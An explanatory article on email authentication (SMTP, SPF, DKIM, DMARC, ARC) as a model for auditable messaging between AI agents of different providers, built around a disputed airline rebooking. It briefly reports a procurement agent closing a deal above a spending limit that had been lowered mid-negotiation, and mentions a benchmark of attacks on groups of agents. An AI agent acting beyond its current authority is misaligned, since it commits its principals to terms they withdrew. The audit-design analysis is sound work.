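# Federated messaging between servers (email and Matrix) as a model for auditable communication among AI agents of different providers

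## What an auditor would need to know about messages between two providers' agents

In federated messaging, independent organisations run their own servers and exchange messages under common rules, with no central operator. Email is the best-known example. Matrix, a more recent one, is a protocol for chat rooms whose history is shared among several servers. Both let account holders at one organisation write to those at another, even when the two organisations compete or have never heard of each other. The same structure could in principle carry messages between AI agents run by different companies and leave a record that an outsider can check.

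An agent is software that plans with a language model, operates tools and exchanges messages for a person or an organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. An agent's provider is the organisation that runs the agent and the server behind it, whether or not that organisation trained the model.

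Agents of different providers do not yet deal with each other much. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that most agents worked on internal tasks or in narrow customer-service roles. The software company Pactum already has agents that negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but the suppliers are still represented by humans.

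A server is a computer that waits for messages and answers them. A domain is an internet name such as a.example. The Domain Name System is the worldwide directory that turns domains into network addresses, and a domain's owner can also publish a cryptographic key in it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data changes. A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

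### A disputed rebooking

Suppose a passenger wants a later flight home. A booking company runs a software agent at a.example, and the airline runs its own at b.example. The booking agent asks for a seat on the evening flight, and the airline agent offers one for €180. The booking agent accepts, but at about the same moment the airline agent withdraws the offer and quotes €240. When the passenger arrives at the gate the next day, the booking company's system shows a confirmed seat at €180, while the airline's system shows a lapsed offer and no sale.

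Both companies have logs, and each log supports the company that kept it. The auditor is whoever has to decide the dispute, which could be a court, a regulator, or the card company that must rule on a refund.

The messages almost certainly travelled over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic in transit. TLS keeps eavesdroppers out and lets each end detect tampering along the way, but it gives an auditor almost no evidence of what was said. Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues (2018), in *TLS-N*, attribute this to the keys. At the start of a session, the two computers agree on secret keys that both of them hold. Each message then carries a short code computed from its text and a shared key, and the receiving computer recomputes the code to check that the text hasn't been altered. The code can't prove to anyone else what was sent, because either end could have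 computed a valid code for any text. TLSNotary, a project that builds tools to get round this problem, observes that the client can "trivially generate fake transcripts locally". The booking company could therefore produce a transcript in which the airline agent confirms the seat at €180, and the airline could produce one in which it refuses, both with correct codes.

A signature is different because the airline never shares its private key. The booking company can check the airline's signature but cannot forge it. The auditor can also check it years later, using only the signed message and the public key. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) specifies a standard way to attach signatures to web requests and responses. It points out that signatures also help because they stay with a message across several connections, while TLS protects only one connection at a time.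 A message may cross more than one connection when, for instance, a gateway ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one to the machine behind it.

Their standard can still mislead an auditor. It uses the word "signature" even for shared-key codes, which have the same weakness as TLS. The signer chooses which parts of the message to cover and can cover the body only through a separate hash, so a careless airline might sign a reply's headers but not the price. The signing time is also only the signer's claim.

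### Five questions

The auditor has to establish who sent the €180 offer. A valid signature under b.example's key shows that the offer came from the airline or from someone who stole the key. It does not show which of the airline's agents wrote the offer, and thousands of identical copies may be running. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish one running instance from another, but here only the airline can assign them.

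If the signature covers a hash of the whole message, nobody can later change €180 to €240 without invalidating the signature. The two companies can still disagree about what the message meant. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have different operational meanings at the two ends, even when both follow the same message format. For example, a price field might hold the total new fare in one system and the surcharge in the other.

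The rebooking probably depends on whether the acceptance came before the withdrawal. Ritzdorf and colleagues explain why two honestly kept logs can disagree about this. When both ends send at the same moment, each sees its own message go out before the other's comes in. The booking company's log will therefore show the acceptance first, while the airline's will show the withdrawal first.

Completeness is even harder to establish, since a company can hand over only genuine signed messages and still mislead the auditor by leaving one out. Ritzdorf and colleagues illustrate part of the problem with a service that quotes share prices. A signed reply of $10 is useless without the request that named the share, as is a signed "yes" from the airline agent without the message it answered. They distinguish proof of origin, which binds the sender of a single message, from proof of receipt and from proof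 of a whole conversation, which establishes what a party sent and received and in what order. Receipt is difficult to prove because the evidence has to come from the recipient, and an airline that wishes it had not received an acceptance has a reason not to acknowledge it.

Their own system, an extension of TLS, can produce proof of a conversation with little overhead. The server keeps a running hash of the data sent in both directions and its order, then signs the result when the client asks. Hashing starts as soon as the connection is set up, so the client cannot omit the beginning. The prototype added less than 1.5 milliseconds per request for replies of up to 10 kilobytes. But the proof covers only one session, and the server can decline to take part.

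The last question is whether the travel agent had the authority to commit its customer to €180. It may not have, even if everything else checks out. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000, realizes partway through a negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. Every message in such an exchange could still carry a valid signature. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, proposes logging, for each action, the chain from the person who gave the original instruction to the agent that carried it out, along with the authority that held along the whole chain at that moment. Without this record, a company can keep an audit log that leaves unclear who acted for whom.

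The answers to these five questions (source, content, order, completeness, authority) have to convince someone who trusts neither provider. Otherwise the auditor has to choose which company to believe when each insists that its own agent behaved correctly.

European law already provides a legal presumption for some items on this list. Article 43 of the EU's regulation on electronic identification covers registered electronic delivery, the digital counterpart of registered post. Data sent through a qualified service is legally presumed to be intact, to have been sent by the identified sender and received by the identified addressee, and to have accurate dates and times. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* (2025) sets standards under which each service archives its evidence, or digests of it, and services of different providers can pass data to each other. Where sender and recipient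 use different services, one service may rely on the other's identity check. These rules cover source, content and receipt, and partly cover order. The presumption does not cover whether an exchange is complete or whether the sender had authority to make the promise. It also depends on trusting delivery services that public bodies supervise, which is much more trust than the strict condition allows.

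### The broken attribution chain

Reid and colleagues work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and their analysis of 10 August 2026 addresses this gap between companies directly. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it and released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the minimum of common rules that binds any two agents:

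- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can set rules for all of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework, which they negotiate among themselves or which a mediating party sets for them.
- In open environments there is no shared framework, and the safest course for an agent is to treat any stranger as a possible adversary.

Federated governance in this scheme differs from federated messaging, which depends on who runs the servers. An online marketplace with a single owner counts as federated governance, even though all its messages may pass through the owner's machines. The rebooking belongs to the federated tier if the airline and the booking company have agreed on terms for their agents, and to the open tier if the airline agent answers any software that contacts it.

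When agents work across organisational boundaries, a characteristic failure is what Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain, in which something goes wrong and nobody can join one side's records to the other's. The airline may have logged every step its agent took, but under a session number that matches nothing in a.example's records. Some experimental evidence suggests that links between records matter more than the volume of logging. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, reports that records linking events across agents were far better for tracing incidents to the responsible agent than the records agent protocols produce by default.

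As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose a federated audit infrastructure with three controls. A shared identity system would link every agent to a responsible party that any counterparty can verify. A shared, tamper-evident log would let participants confirm that no counterparty had altered it. Each participant would sign the record of what its agents did inside its own systems.

They caution that signing "does not prove the action happened". It records that the participant committed itself to the account. The airline can sign an entry stating that no acceptance ever arrived, and the entry may be false. The commitment is still useful because the airline can no longer give the regulator one account and later give the court another. The auditor can also compare the signed entry with whatever the airline's server sent to a.example at the time.

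The proposal specifies what the infrastructure must achieve but not how to build it. Reid and colleagues take the idea of a shared log from the AIUC-1 standard, which discusses it within a single organisation, and extend it to several companies. The proposal is weaker on identity. They argue that in open environments, no party may have the standing to issue identities to every agent, and that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control. Email and Matrix identify only the organisation, by its domain, and rely on it to vouch for its own users. Some harms also arise from many individually reasonable actions, in which case even a complete log would contain no decisive step for the auditor to find.

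### Three ways to carry the messages

How many of the five answers an auditor can get depends largely on the route the messages take. In the simplest arrangement, the travel agent connects directly to the airline's server, and each company logs what it chooses. Without signatures, the auditor gets two private logs and can't tell which is right if they differ. If the agents sign every message, each company holds the other's signed messages, which largely settles source and content. Order and completeness still depend on which records each company decides to hand over.

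A central platform would carry every message through a single operator, giving the auditor one log in one order, which would make gaps easier to spot. But the operator could alter or withhold the log, so the auditor would have to trust the operator instead of the two providers. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham defines centralisation as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from the use of an internet function. Such an operator can also shut participants out. Nottingham grants that centralisation sometimes helps, partly because the public can concentrate its limited attention on one place. An airline might still object if the platform belonged to a competitor with an interest in its prices.

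Nottingham describes email as a system in which anyone may set up a mail server and common rules let it connect with the rest. With federated servers, the travel agent hands its message to the server at a.example, which can sign it for the domain before passing it to the server at b.example. That server stores the message and replies the same way. The exchange leaves at least two copies, held by organisations with opposed interests. The airline can delete its copy of the acceptance but not the one at a.example.

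That second copy doesn't prove when a message was written, because the booking company could have written its acceptance the next morning and signed it with an earlier time. The auditor therefore also needs a confirmation that the airline's server made on receipt. The copies don't help if the agents made their deal over another channel, or if both providers agreed to falsify the record. With email, each organisation keeps its own mailboxes and there is no common sequence of messages, while Matrix gives every participating server a copy of one shared history, in which each signed event refers back to earlier ones.

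## Email between domains, from open relay to domain signatures, 1982 to 2015

Mail servers pass messages to each other by SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, defined it for the ARPA Internet, where domains were still "a recently introduced concept". Klensin (2008) rewrote the standard, and Klensin (2025) is a draft replacement, both under the same title. The basic exchange has hardly changed. The 2008 standard reuses Postel's sample session with new host names, in which Smith writes to Jones, Green and Brown, and Green has no mailbox.

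### From a.example to b.example

Suppose the booking agent emails its acceptance of the €180 seat from agent@a.example to fares@b.example. It logs in to the server at a.example and hands over the message, a step called submission. The login ties the message to one account, and no later server repeats that check.

To find the machine that accepts mail for b.example, the sending server then looks up the domain's MX (mail exchanger) records in the Domain Name System (DNS). Each record names a server and gives it a preference number. The sending server tries the one with the lowest number first and works up the list. If b.example publishes no MX records, it tries the address of b.example itself. The airline can therefore change machines, or hire a mail company, without changing anybody's email address.

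Once connected, the two servers go through a fixed sequence of commands and numbered replies:

1. The sending server introduces itself with EHLO and its own name.
2. MAIL FROM gives the address to which failure reports should go.
3. RCPT TO names a recipient, once for each. The server at b.example replies 250 if it will take mail for that mailbox and 550 if no such mailbox exists.
4. DATA announces the message. After a 354 reply, the sending server transmits the headers and the text, and finishes with a line that holds a single full stop.
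5. The server at b.example stores the message and replies 250, or refuses it with an error code.

The addresses in MAIL FROM and RCPT TO form the envelope. The From, To, Subject and Date lines that a recipient reads are headers, which travel inside the message. Klensin warns that there is no inherent relationship between the addresses on the envelope and those in the headers. They often differ for good reasons. The recipient of a blind copy is on the envelope but in no header, and a mailing list puts its administrator on the envelope as the sender so that failure reports don't go to the author. On final delivery, the receiving server copies the envelope's sender into a Return-Path line at the top of the message, but the message may contain no record of the envelope's recipients.

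The 250 reply after the full stop transfers custody of the message from a.example to b.example. By sending it, Klensin writes, "the receiver takes full responsibility for the message", and it must not lose the message "for frivolous reasons" such as a later crash. a.example must keep the message and go on trying until the reply arrives, after which b.example must deliver the message or report that it couldn't. Postel had already required a server that accepted mail for relaying to notify the sender if it couldn't deliver it. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same handover for messages between agents.

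If the connection drops just before the reply arrives, both servers hold the message and a.example sends it again, so the airline agent may receive the same acceptance twice. Klensin asks senders to wait ten minutes for this reply, because giving up too early produces duplicates.

The 250 reply is the closest thing in email to the receipt an auditor wants, but it is a weak one. It is an unsigned line of text, so the booking company could make it up as easily as log it.

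### Retries, failure notices and Received lines

If b.example's server is down or replies with a temporary error, the message waits in a queue at a.example. Klensin suggests two attempts in the first hour and one every two or three hours after that, and says a sender should generally keep trying for at least four or five days, which comes to about 35 to 60 attempts. This schedule is far too slow for the rebooking, because the evening flight may have landed days before a.example reports that the acceptance never arrived. A log entry showing that the booking agent sent its acceptance at noon therefore doesn't show when, or whether, it arrived. An agent that needs an answer by six o'clock has to state the deadline in the message and track it itself.

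When a.example gives up, or when b.example accepts the message but can't deliver it, the server holding the message sends a failure notice to the envelope sender. Postel's example notice begins, "Sorry JOE, your message to SAM@HOSTZ.ARPA lost." The notice has an empty envelope sender, so that servers don't keep sending each other notices about failed notices.

Spam has weakened the rule that a server must either deliver mail or return it. Klensin concedes that servers may in practice drop a message without telling anyone, calls this "extremely dangerous", and asks operators to do it only with mail that is almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise unwanted. So the airline's spam filter could discard the acceptance after the airline's server had replied 250. The booking company's log would then show a delivered message and the airline agent's log would show nothing, even though nobody had falsified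 either log.

Each server that accepts the message also adds a Received line at the top. The line gives the name the sending machine claimed, ideally the network address the connection came from, the receiving server's name, and the date and time. Servers must not delete, change or reorder earlier lines, so the lines show the route from bottom to top. In Postel's example, Joe dates a message 15:01:01. It reaches one relay at 15:01:59, another at 15:15:13 and Sam's machine at 15:27:39.

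Nothing enforces the rule against tampering with Received lines. A forger can write false ones before sending the message, and a dishonest server can edit those already there, so an auditor can trust a line only as much as the server that added it. The lines still help match two companies' records, which Reid and colleagues found was often impossible. Many servers put their own queue number in both the Received line and the text of the 250 reply. If a.example logs the reply, its log entry and the airline's copy of the message contain the same number.

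### Who keeps a copy, and for how long

Strictly, SMTP guarantees only one stored copy of a message at a time. The server at a.example, and any relay on the way, must keep the message until the next server accepts responsibility for it, and may then delete it. Once b.example's server has put the message in a mailbox, the message is outside SMTP, and Klensin leaves its handling to the receiving site's "host mail conventions".

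Federation is attractive to an auditor because two parties with opposing interests each hold a copy of the messages, but those copies come from habits outside the protocol. Mail software usually files what it sends, inboxes usually keep what they receive, and some organisations archive everything because a law or an internal rule requires it. Each organisation pays for its own storage and answers to its own regulators, and no central operator imposes a common retention period. The airline might keep mail for seven years and the booking company for thirty days. Agents make this worse if their developers treat the mailbox as a queue and have the software delete each message after processing it.

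### Any name on the envelope

In Postel's 1982 protocol, the sending machine supplies its own name, the sender address in MAIL FROM, and any From line, and the receiving server is given no way to check them. Anyone who could connect to b.example could therefore send a message as agent@a.example accepting or declining an offer.

Relaying made such forgeries harder to trace. In 1982 many machines were on networks with no direct connection between them, and a server attached to two of these networks would carry mail from one to the other. A server that relays mail for any sender and any recipient is an open relay. Klensin notes that people later used other sites' relays to hide where hostile mail came from, and that some sites responded by relaying only for known sources. A forger could no longer hide behind those sites' relays, but could still connect to b.example directly.

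Klensin considered attempts by mail systems to stop people from entering addresses other than their own in the sender fields "largely misguided", since one person may legitimately send mail on behalf of another. Klensin argued that real security comes only from end-to-end methods, in which authors sign the message bodies themselves with systems such as PGP or S/MIME. Such signatures would suit an auditor well because they would belong to the agent and not to its mail server. But every author would need a key, and every reader would need software to check the signatures. Mail operators instead adopted three fixes that work on whole domains: SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

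### SPF: which machines may send

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain publishes the network addresses from which its mail may come. Wong and Schlitt published it as an experimental specification in 2006, and a revised version joined the standards track in 2014. The booking company might put this line in the DNS:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:mailhost.example -all`

It permits one machine at the booking company and any machines that mailhost.example lists, and the `-all` at the end rejects the rest. When a connection comes in, the server at b.example takes the domain from MAIL FROM, fetches that domain's record and compares its entries, from left to right, with the connecting address, and the first match decides the result. If the record ended in `~all`, an unlisted machine would get a "softfail", which receivers usually treat as a reason for suspicion but not refusal. If the envelope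 sender is empty, as in a failure notice, the server checks the name from EHLO instead.

SPF checks whether the domain on the envelope lists the sending server, but it doesn't check the message itself. A forger can put their own domain on the envelope, pass SPF, and still write agent@a.example in the From line that the recipient reads. A forwarded message may also fail SPF, because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list.

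The bigger problem for an auditor is that nobody can repeat the check later, because it depends on the address of a connection that has closed and on a DNS record that may have changed. The auditor has to rely on b.example's own note of the result.

### DKIM: a signature that stays with the message

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) leaves evidence in the message itself. Allman, Callas and colleagues, who worked at Sendmail, PGP, Yahoo and Cisco, published the first standards-track version as *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2007). Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy published a revision under the same title in 2011, and the RFC Editor's *STD 76, RFC 6376 on DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2013) announced it as a full Internet Standard.

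The server at a.example signs each outgoing message. Before signing, it encodes any characters outside the basic set that every mail server handles, such as the € sign, because a relay that converted them would break the signature.

Mail systems make other harmless changes, such as rewrapping a long header line. DKIM therefore hashes a canonical form of the message, a tidied copy used only for the calculation. The "simple" form tolerates almost no change. The "relaxed" form puts header names into lower case, rejoins wrapped header lines, shrinks each run of spaces to one and drops spaces at the ends of lines. With either form, a change from €180 to €240 would still make verification fail.

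The server hashes the canonical body and writes the result, called bh, into a new header field named DKIM-Signature. It also lists there the headers that it is going to sign. From is compulsory. Crocker and colleagues recommend Subject, Date, To and the fields that link a reply to its original, and advise leaving out Received and Return-Path, since other servers add or change those. The signature itself, b, comes last:

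```
bh = hash(canonical body)
b  = sign(private key,
          hash(listed headers + DKIM-Signature field with b left empty))
```

Because bh sits inside the field that b covers, one signature binds the headers and the text together.

A domain can have many keys, and each has a name called a selector. If a.example signs with the selector nov2026, the public key is in the DNS under nov2026._domainkey.a.example. To replace a key, the domain publishes the new one beside the old, starts signing with the new one, and withdraws the old one once mail in transit has had time to arrive. Selectors also let a domain give a key to an outside company, or a separate key to each user. The booking company could likewise issue one key per agent.

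To verify the acceptance, the server at b.example reads the domain and selector from the signature field and fetches the public key. If the DNS doesn't respond, the server may try again later. If the record is missing or its key is blank (meaning a.example has revoked it), verification fails. Otherwise the server rebuilds the canonical body, hashes it and compares the result with bh. It then hashes the listed headers together with the signature field and uses the public key to check b against that hash. If both checks succeed, this establishes that a.example has accepted some responsibility for the message. If the signature is bad, Crocker and colleagues tell the receiver to treat the message as unsigned, because honest intermediaries break signatures too.

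An optional tag called l can limit the signature to the first part of the body, so that it still verifies after a mailing list adds a footer. If the airline's offer carried this tag, somebody could append "including two checked bags" without invalidating the signature. With l set to zero, somebody could replace the entire text. An auditor should treat everything past the limit as unsigned.

Crocker and colleagues designed DKIM for checking messages at delivery. They state that "message archiving is not a design goal", and they advise receivers to verify promptly because the signer may remove the key at any time. They require at least 1,024 bits for long-lived keys, and note that keys can be short-lived because domains can replace them regularly. This design suits a message that spends a few hours in transit, but an auditor checking the signature two years later needs a saved copy of the public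 key, proof that a.example published it, and reason to believe that nobody has broken the key in the meantime.

### DMARC: matching the visible sender

A valid DKIM signature can come from any domain. Someone who owns c.example can sign with c.example's key, write agent@a.example in the From line and still pass, because Crocker and colleagues left it to the receiver to compare the signing domain with the author's address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) makes that comparison. It came out in March 2015 as an informational document, not a standard.

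Under DMARC, the receiving server passes a message if the domain in the visible From line matches either the envelope domain that SPF verified or the signature domain that DKIM verified. In strict mode the two domains must be identical, while in relaxed mode, the default, they need only belong to the same registered domain, so a signature by mail.a.example counts for a.example.

The domain publishes its policy in the DNS, here under _dmarc.a.example:

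`v=DMARC1; p=reject; adkim=s; rua=mailto:reports@a.example`

The p tag states what the owner of a.example would like receivers to do with mail that fails: nothing special (none), treat it as suspicious, typically by filing it as spam (quarantine), or refuse it (reject). Receivers may decide otherwise. The adkim tag sets signature matching to strict. The rua tag gives an address for aggregate reports, which receivers normally send once a day. Each report lists the machines that sent mail under a.example's name, how many messages each sent, and whether they passed. Domain owners can also request reports on individual failures.

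If b.example honours a "reject" policy, a forger who wants to send mail as agent@a.example has to steal a signing key, tamper with the DNS or take over a machine permitted to send the domain's mail.

### A signed header from November 2026

Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, wrote to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind these mail standards. The list's public archive shows the whole header, including this signature for the author's domain, mnot.net:

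| Tag | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | Version of DKIM |
| a | rsa-sha256 | RSA signature over a SHA-256 hash |
| c | relaxed/relaxed | Relaxed canonical form for headers and for body |
| d | mnot.net | Domain that takes responsibility |
| s | fm1 | Selector, so the key is at fm1._domainkey.mnot.net |
| h | from:from:subject:subject:reply-to and twelve more entries | Headers that the signature covers |
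| t | 1795641152 | Signing time in seconds since 1970: 21:12:32 UTC on 25 November 2026 |
| x | 1795727552 | Expiry, exactly one day later |
| bh | Gdcfiefs… | Hash of the body |
| b | oNPYiqHA… | The signature |

The repeated names in the h tag are deliberate. The message has one From line, but the tag lists "from" twice. The extra entry records that there was no second From line, so adding one would make the signature fail. The tag also lists "reply-to", which the message lacks, so the signature would also fail if someone added a Reply-To line to divert replies.

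The expiry date would not stop an auditor from checking a signature later, because Crocker and colleagues say that a verifier should compare that date with the time the message first arrived, if a reliable record of that time exists.

Another signature, by the domain messagingengine.com, has the same body hash and signing time. That domain belongs to Fastmail, Nottingham's mail host. Fastmail evidently made both signatures, which means it holds a private key for mnot.net.

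The IETF's server recorded its own findings in an Authentication-Results header. Both signatures passed. SPF passed because mnot.net lists 202.12.124.144, the machine that made the connection, as a permitted sender. DMARC also passed, and the header shows mnot.net's policy for failures as "quarantine".

The recorded times are consistent. The author's computer dated the message 21:12:27 UTC, Fastmail's server received it at 21:12:31 and signed it a second later, and the IETF's server received it at 21:12:39. Of these times, the signature covers only the Date line and the signing time. It does not cover the arrival time at the IETF's server, which is the one time the sender could not choose. The list software also appears to have added its own tag to the start of the subject after the message was signed, in which case the archived copy would no longer verify.

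### What the domain vouches for

In email, the domain is the only identity that a stranger can check. Klensin allows only the host named after the @ to interpret the part of an address before it, so b.example's server isn't supposed to infer anything from the word "agent" there. DKIM has an optional tag, i, that names the user or agent for whom the domain signs. The booking company could use this tag for an identifier of one running instance, of the kind that Reid and colleagues recommend. But only the operator of a.example decides what the identifier means, and Crocker and colleagues caution that reliance on it should be "strictly limited".

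The server usually holds the private key and the agent has only a login, so the company that vouches for an agent can also write in the agent's name. An administrator at a.example could write an acceptance that the agent never produced, or alter one between submission and signing, and the signature would still verify. A hosting company like Fastmail can do the same with its customers' domains.

This hardly matters to the airline if the booking company is responsible for both its agent and its staff. But it is a serious problem for anyone investigating the agent, because the company could blame its software for a manager's decision, or a manager for the software's. Giving each agent its own key would help only a little, because the company controls the DNS records and can publish another key for the same agent at any time.

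### The five audit questions for a signed email in 2015

Suppose both companies sign all their mail with DKIM, have kept it, and publish a DMARC policy of "reject", and the auditor has authentic copies of the public keys. The signatures then identify the company that sent each message, but still not the individual agent.

A domain signature protects a message's content from undetected changes if it covers the whole body and the headers that matter. It doesn't cover the envelope, so an auditor can't use it to tell where the server really sent the message. For the same reason, someone can replay a signed message by sending it again to new recipients.

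Signatures only partly establish the order of messages. A signed reply can identify the message it answers in its In-Reply-To header, which helps an auditor match a "yes" to its question. But the header refers to that message by its Message-ID, a label the sender made up, rather than by a hash of its text. The airline could sign one offer at €180 and another at €240 under the same label, and then dispute which of them the booking agent had accepted. The booking agent could prevent this by quoting the full offer in its reply. If the acceptance and the withdrawal crossed, the auditor has, for each message, the sender's signed claim about when it was sent and the recipient's unsigned record of when it arrived.

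Email's technical mechanisms are weakest at showing that a record is complete. SMTP does not number messages, so a missing one leaves no gap in the numbering. DMARC's aggregate reports offer a weak check, though their designers probably never intended it. If the airline's server reported twelve messages from a.example on the day in question and the airline now produces only eleven, it must account for the twelfth. It sent that count to the other party before there was any dispute, in an email that it can sign. However, the reports contain no message text, and receivers can choose not to send them.

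None of the three repairs establishes whether a sender has the authority to make a commitment. A domain that signs a message claims "some responsibility" for it, and that claim is the same for a newsletter as for a contract. The booking agent needed a mandate from its customer to commit the customer to €180. It could attach the mandate to the email, but the mail servers would not check it.

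## Signed email as evidence, its failures and its repair, 2016 to 2026

The designers of DKIM expected receiving servers to check a signature once, on arrival. Since 2016, journalists and security researchers have used the same signatures to decide whether leaked emails are genuine, sometimes years after delivery. These cases are a hard test of signed mail as evidence, because the people who supplied the emails were often anonymous and had motives of their own.

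### The Podesta emails

In October 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the Gmail account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. WikiLeaks had to persuade readers that it hadn't altered them, so it showed the result of a DKIM check with each message, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2020).

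One of the emails suggested that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given debate questions to the campaign in advance. Brazile suggested that someone had doctored it. The security researcher Robert Graham, writing for Errata Security (2016), checked the email's signature against the public key of hillaryclinton.com and found it valid. This meant that nobody without the private key could have changed the text after the campaign's server signed it. According to Fox News' *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*, the check took Graham less than five minutes with widely available software.

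The signed message was a reply from Jennifer Palmieri, the campaign's communications director, with Brazile's email quoted underneath. The signature shows that the campaign's server sent a message containing those words, but it is only indirect evidence that Brazile wrote them, because her own domain had not signed the reply. If an airline's agent misquoted an acceptance in its reply, that reply would still carry a valid signature.

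The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks* describes a check of all the emails published by then, nearly 23,000. About a quarter passed and another quarter failed. The conservative outlet's headline overstates the result, since the test authenticated only a quarter of the emails. But the failures don't show tampering either. ProPublica had the same problem in 2017, when it examined emails that President Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz had allegedly sent to a critic. Its article *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* warns that old messages often fail because the domain has since changed its key.

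Even if every signature had verified, readers could not have learned from the signatures who typed each email or what was said in a phone call that would explain a puzzling one. WikiLeaks could also have withheld any number of messages without causing any signature to fail.

### Who had the key?

Cryptographers argued about the Podesta emails on a public mailing list. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, checked a couple of the leaked messages with open-source scripts and found the signatures valid. An objection in the same thread, under the same title, was that the private key has to be kept on a server that handles outgoing mail. An attacker who breaks into that server can probably copy the key along with the stored mail, and then sign any message with any date.

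Levine replied that the thieves had tricked Podesta into giving up a password, and there was no evidence of a break-in at Gmail. Jon Callas, who had helped write the DKIM standard, accepted this in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (2016) but pointed out that such keys had been sitting on exposed mail servers "for ages".

Given what was known, Levine had the better argument about Podesta. The objection is much stronger in the rebooking dispute, because each company legitimately holds its own key and can put any date on its own messages, though it can't forge the other company's messages. A company's signature is therefore strong evidence against that company but weak evidence in its favour.

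### Withdrawn and published keys

Domains replace their DKIM keys so that a stolen key soon becomes useless, but an auditor then needs saved copies of the old public keys to verify old messages. The booking company shouldn't be the only one to keep those copies, because it could substitute a different key. Independent logs of keys and hashes can solve this problem.

In 2020, Green argued on *Cryptography Engineering* that large providers such as Google should go further, changing their keys often and publishing each private key after use. Anyone could then forge a past email with a valid signature, so the signature on a stolen email would no longer prove that it was real. Willison's *Ok Google* summarises the reason for the proposal, which is that DKIM turned out to help blackmailers prove to a buyer or the public that stolen emails are real. Gmail's users never asked for that proof, and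 spam filters need it only while a message is in transit.

Specter, Park and Green built deniability into the signature scheme itself in *KeyForge* (2021). The sending server signs with a short-lived key and later publishes a small piece of data from which anyone can compute the expired keys. A server that receives the message promptly can trust the signature because nobody else could have made it yet, but a stranger who sees the message a month later can't tell it from a forgery. The prototype signed faster than DKIM with 2,048-bit RSA keys and used 42% less bandwidth per message.

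Publishing old private keys would take away useful evidence. If the keys had been public, ProPublica could not have used DKIM to authenticate the Kasowitz emails, and the Associated Press could not have used it in 2018 on leaked emails about a Russian lawyer. A customer with a signed promise from a company would lose their evidence too.

An auditor of agents wants the lasting proof of origin that Green wants to abolish. A domain can serve both aims because DKIM lets it hold many keys. The booking company could sign its employees' mail with keys that it later publishes, and its agents' mail with keys that it never releases. An independent party could also timestamp the acceptance by recording its hash before the company published the private key. The auditor would then know that nobody had used the published key to forge the message. Agent mail also contains private information, however, and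 a thief who stole the rebooking messages would have provable details of where the passenger was going.

### Valid signatures on resent messages

Because a DKIM signature doesn't cover the envelope, a spammer can send one message through a reputable provider, collect the signed copy and resend it to a million other people. Every copy verifies, so the provider gets blamed for all of them. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, explain that this replay gets around any limit the provider set on how many messages its customer could send.

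Receivers can't simply refuse identical messages, because newsletters and mailing lists also produce them in bulk. Among agents, even one extra copy could do harm. If somebody sent the booking agent's acceptance again a week later, an airline agent that checked only the signature might book a second seat. Each offer should therefore have its own identifier, which the airline accepts only once.

### Servers that read the same message differently

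Other attacks exploit differences in how programs read the same message, even when each program works as intended. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) describes 18 types of attack, tested on 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, all of which were vulnerable to some of them. In a simple case, a malformed message contains two From lines, and the server checks one against the signature while the reader's mail program displays the other. Receivers can prevent this by refusing malformed messages, and signers can help by listing From twice in the signature, as Nottingham's mail host does.

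Longin, of the security consultancy SEC Consult, disclosed a related flaw called SMTP smuggling in 2023. Servers differed in which line-ending characters they required around the full stop that ends a message. An attacker could therefore write a sequence that one server forwarded as ordinary text and the next treated as the end of the message. The second server then processed the text after it as a new message, with a sender the attacker had chosen. The forged message came from a server that SPF permitted, so it could pass DMARC too. Mail operators and software makers fixed the flaw by rejecting or normalising non-standard line endings.

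The smuggled message would have no valid DKIM signature from the domain it impersonated. An auditor who requires that signature, rather than accepting a record that DMARC passed, would catch the message. The sender-line attack is harder to catch afterwards, because the auditor would need both the message exactly as it arrived and the text that the server extracted and gave to the agent.

### Forwarding, mailing lists and ARC

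Honest intermediaries can also cause genuine mail to be rejected. Forwarding breaks SPF, and the tags and footers that many mailing lists add break DKIM. A message that fails both checks fails DMARC, and a receiver that honours a "reject" policy refuses it. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, point out that the author's domain can't prevent this by listing every forwarder, because it doesn't know them all.

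ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) was an experimental remedy. Each participating intermediary adds three header fields. The first records whether SPF, DKIM and DMARC passed when the message arrived, the second signs the message in its current form, and the third signs the ARC fields added so far. The final receiver can then see that a mailing list recorded a valid signature before the list's own changes broke it.

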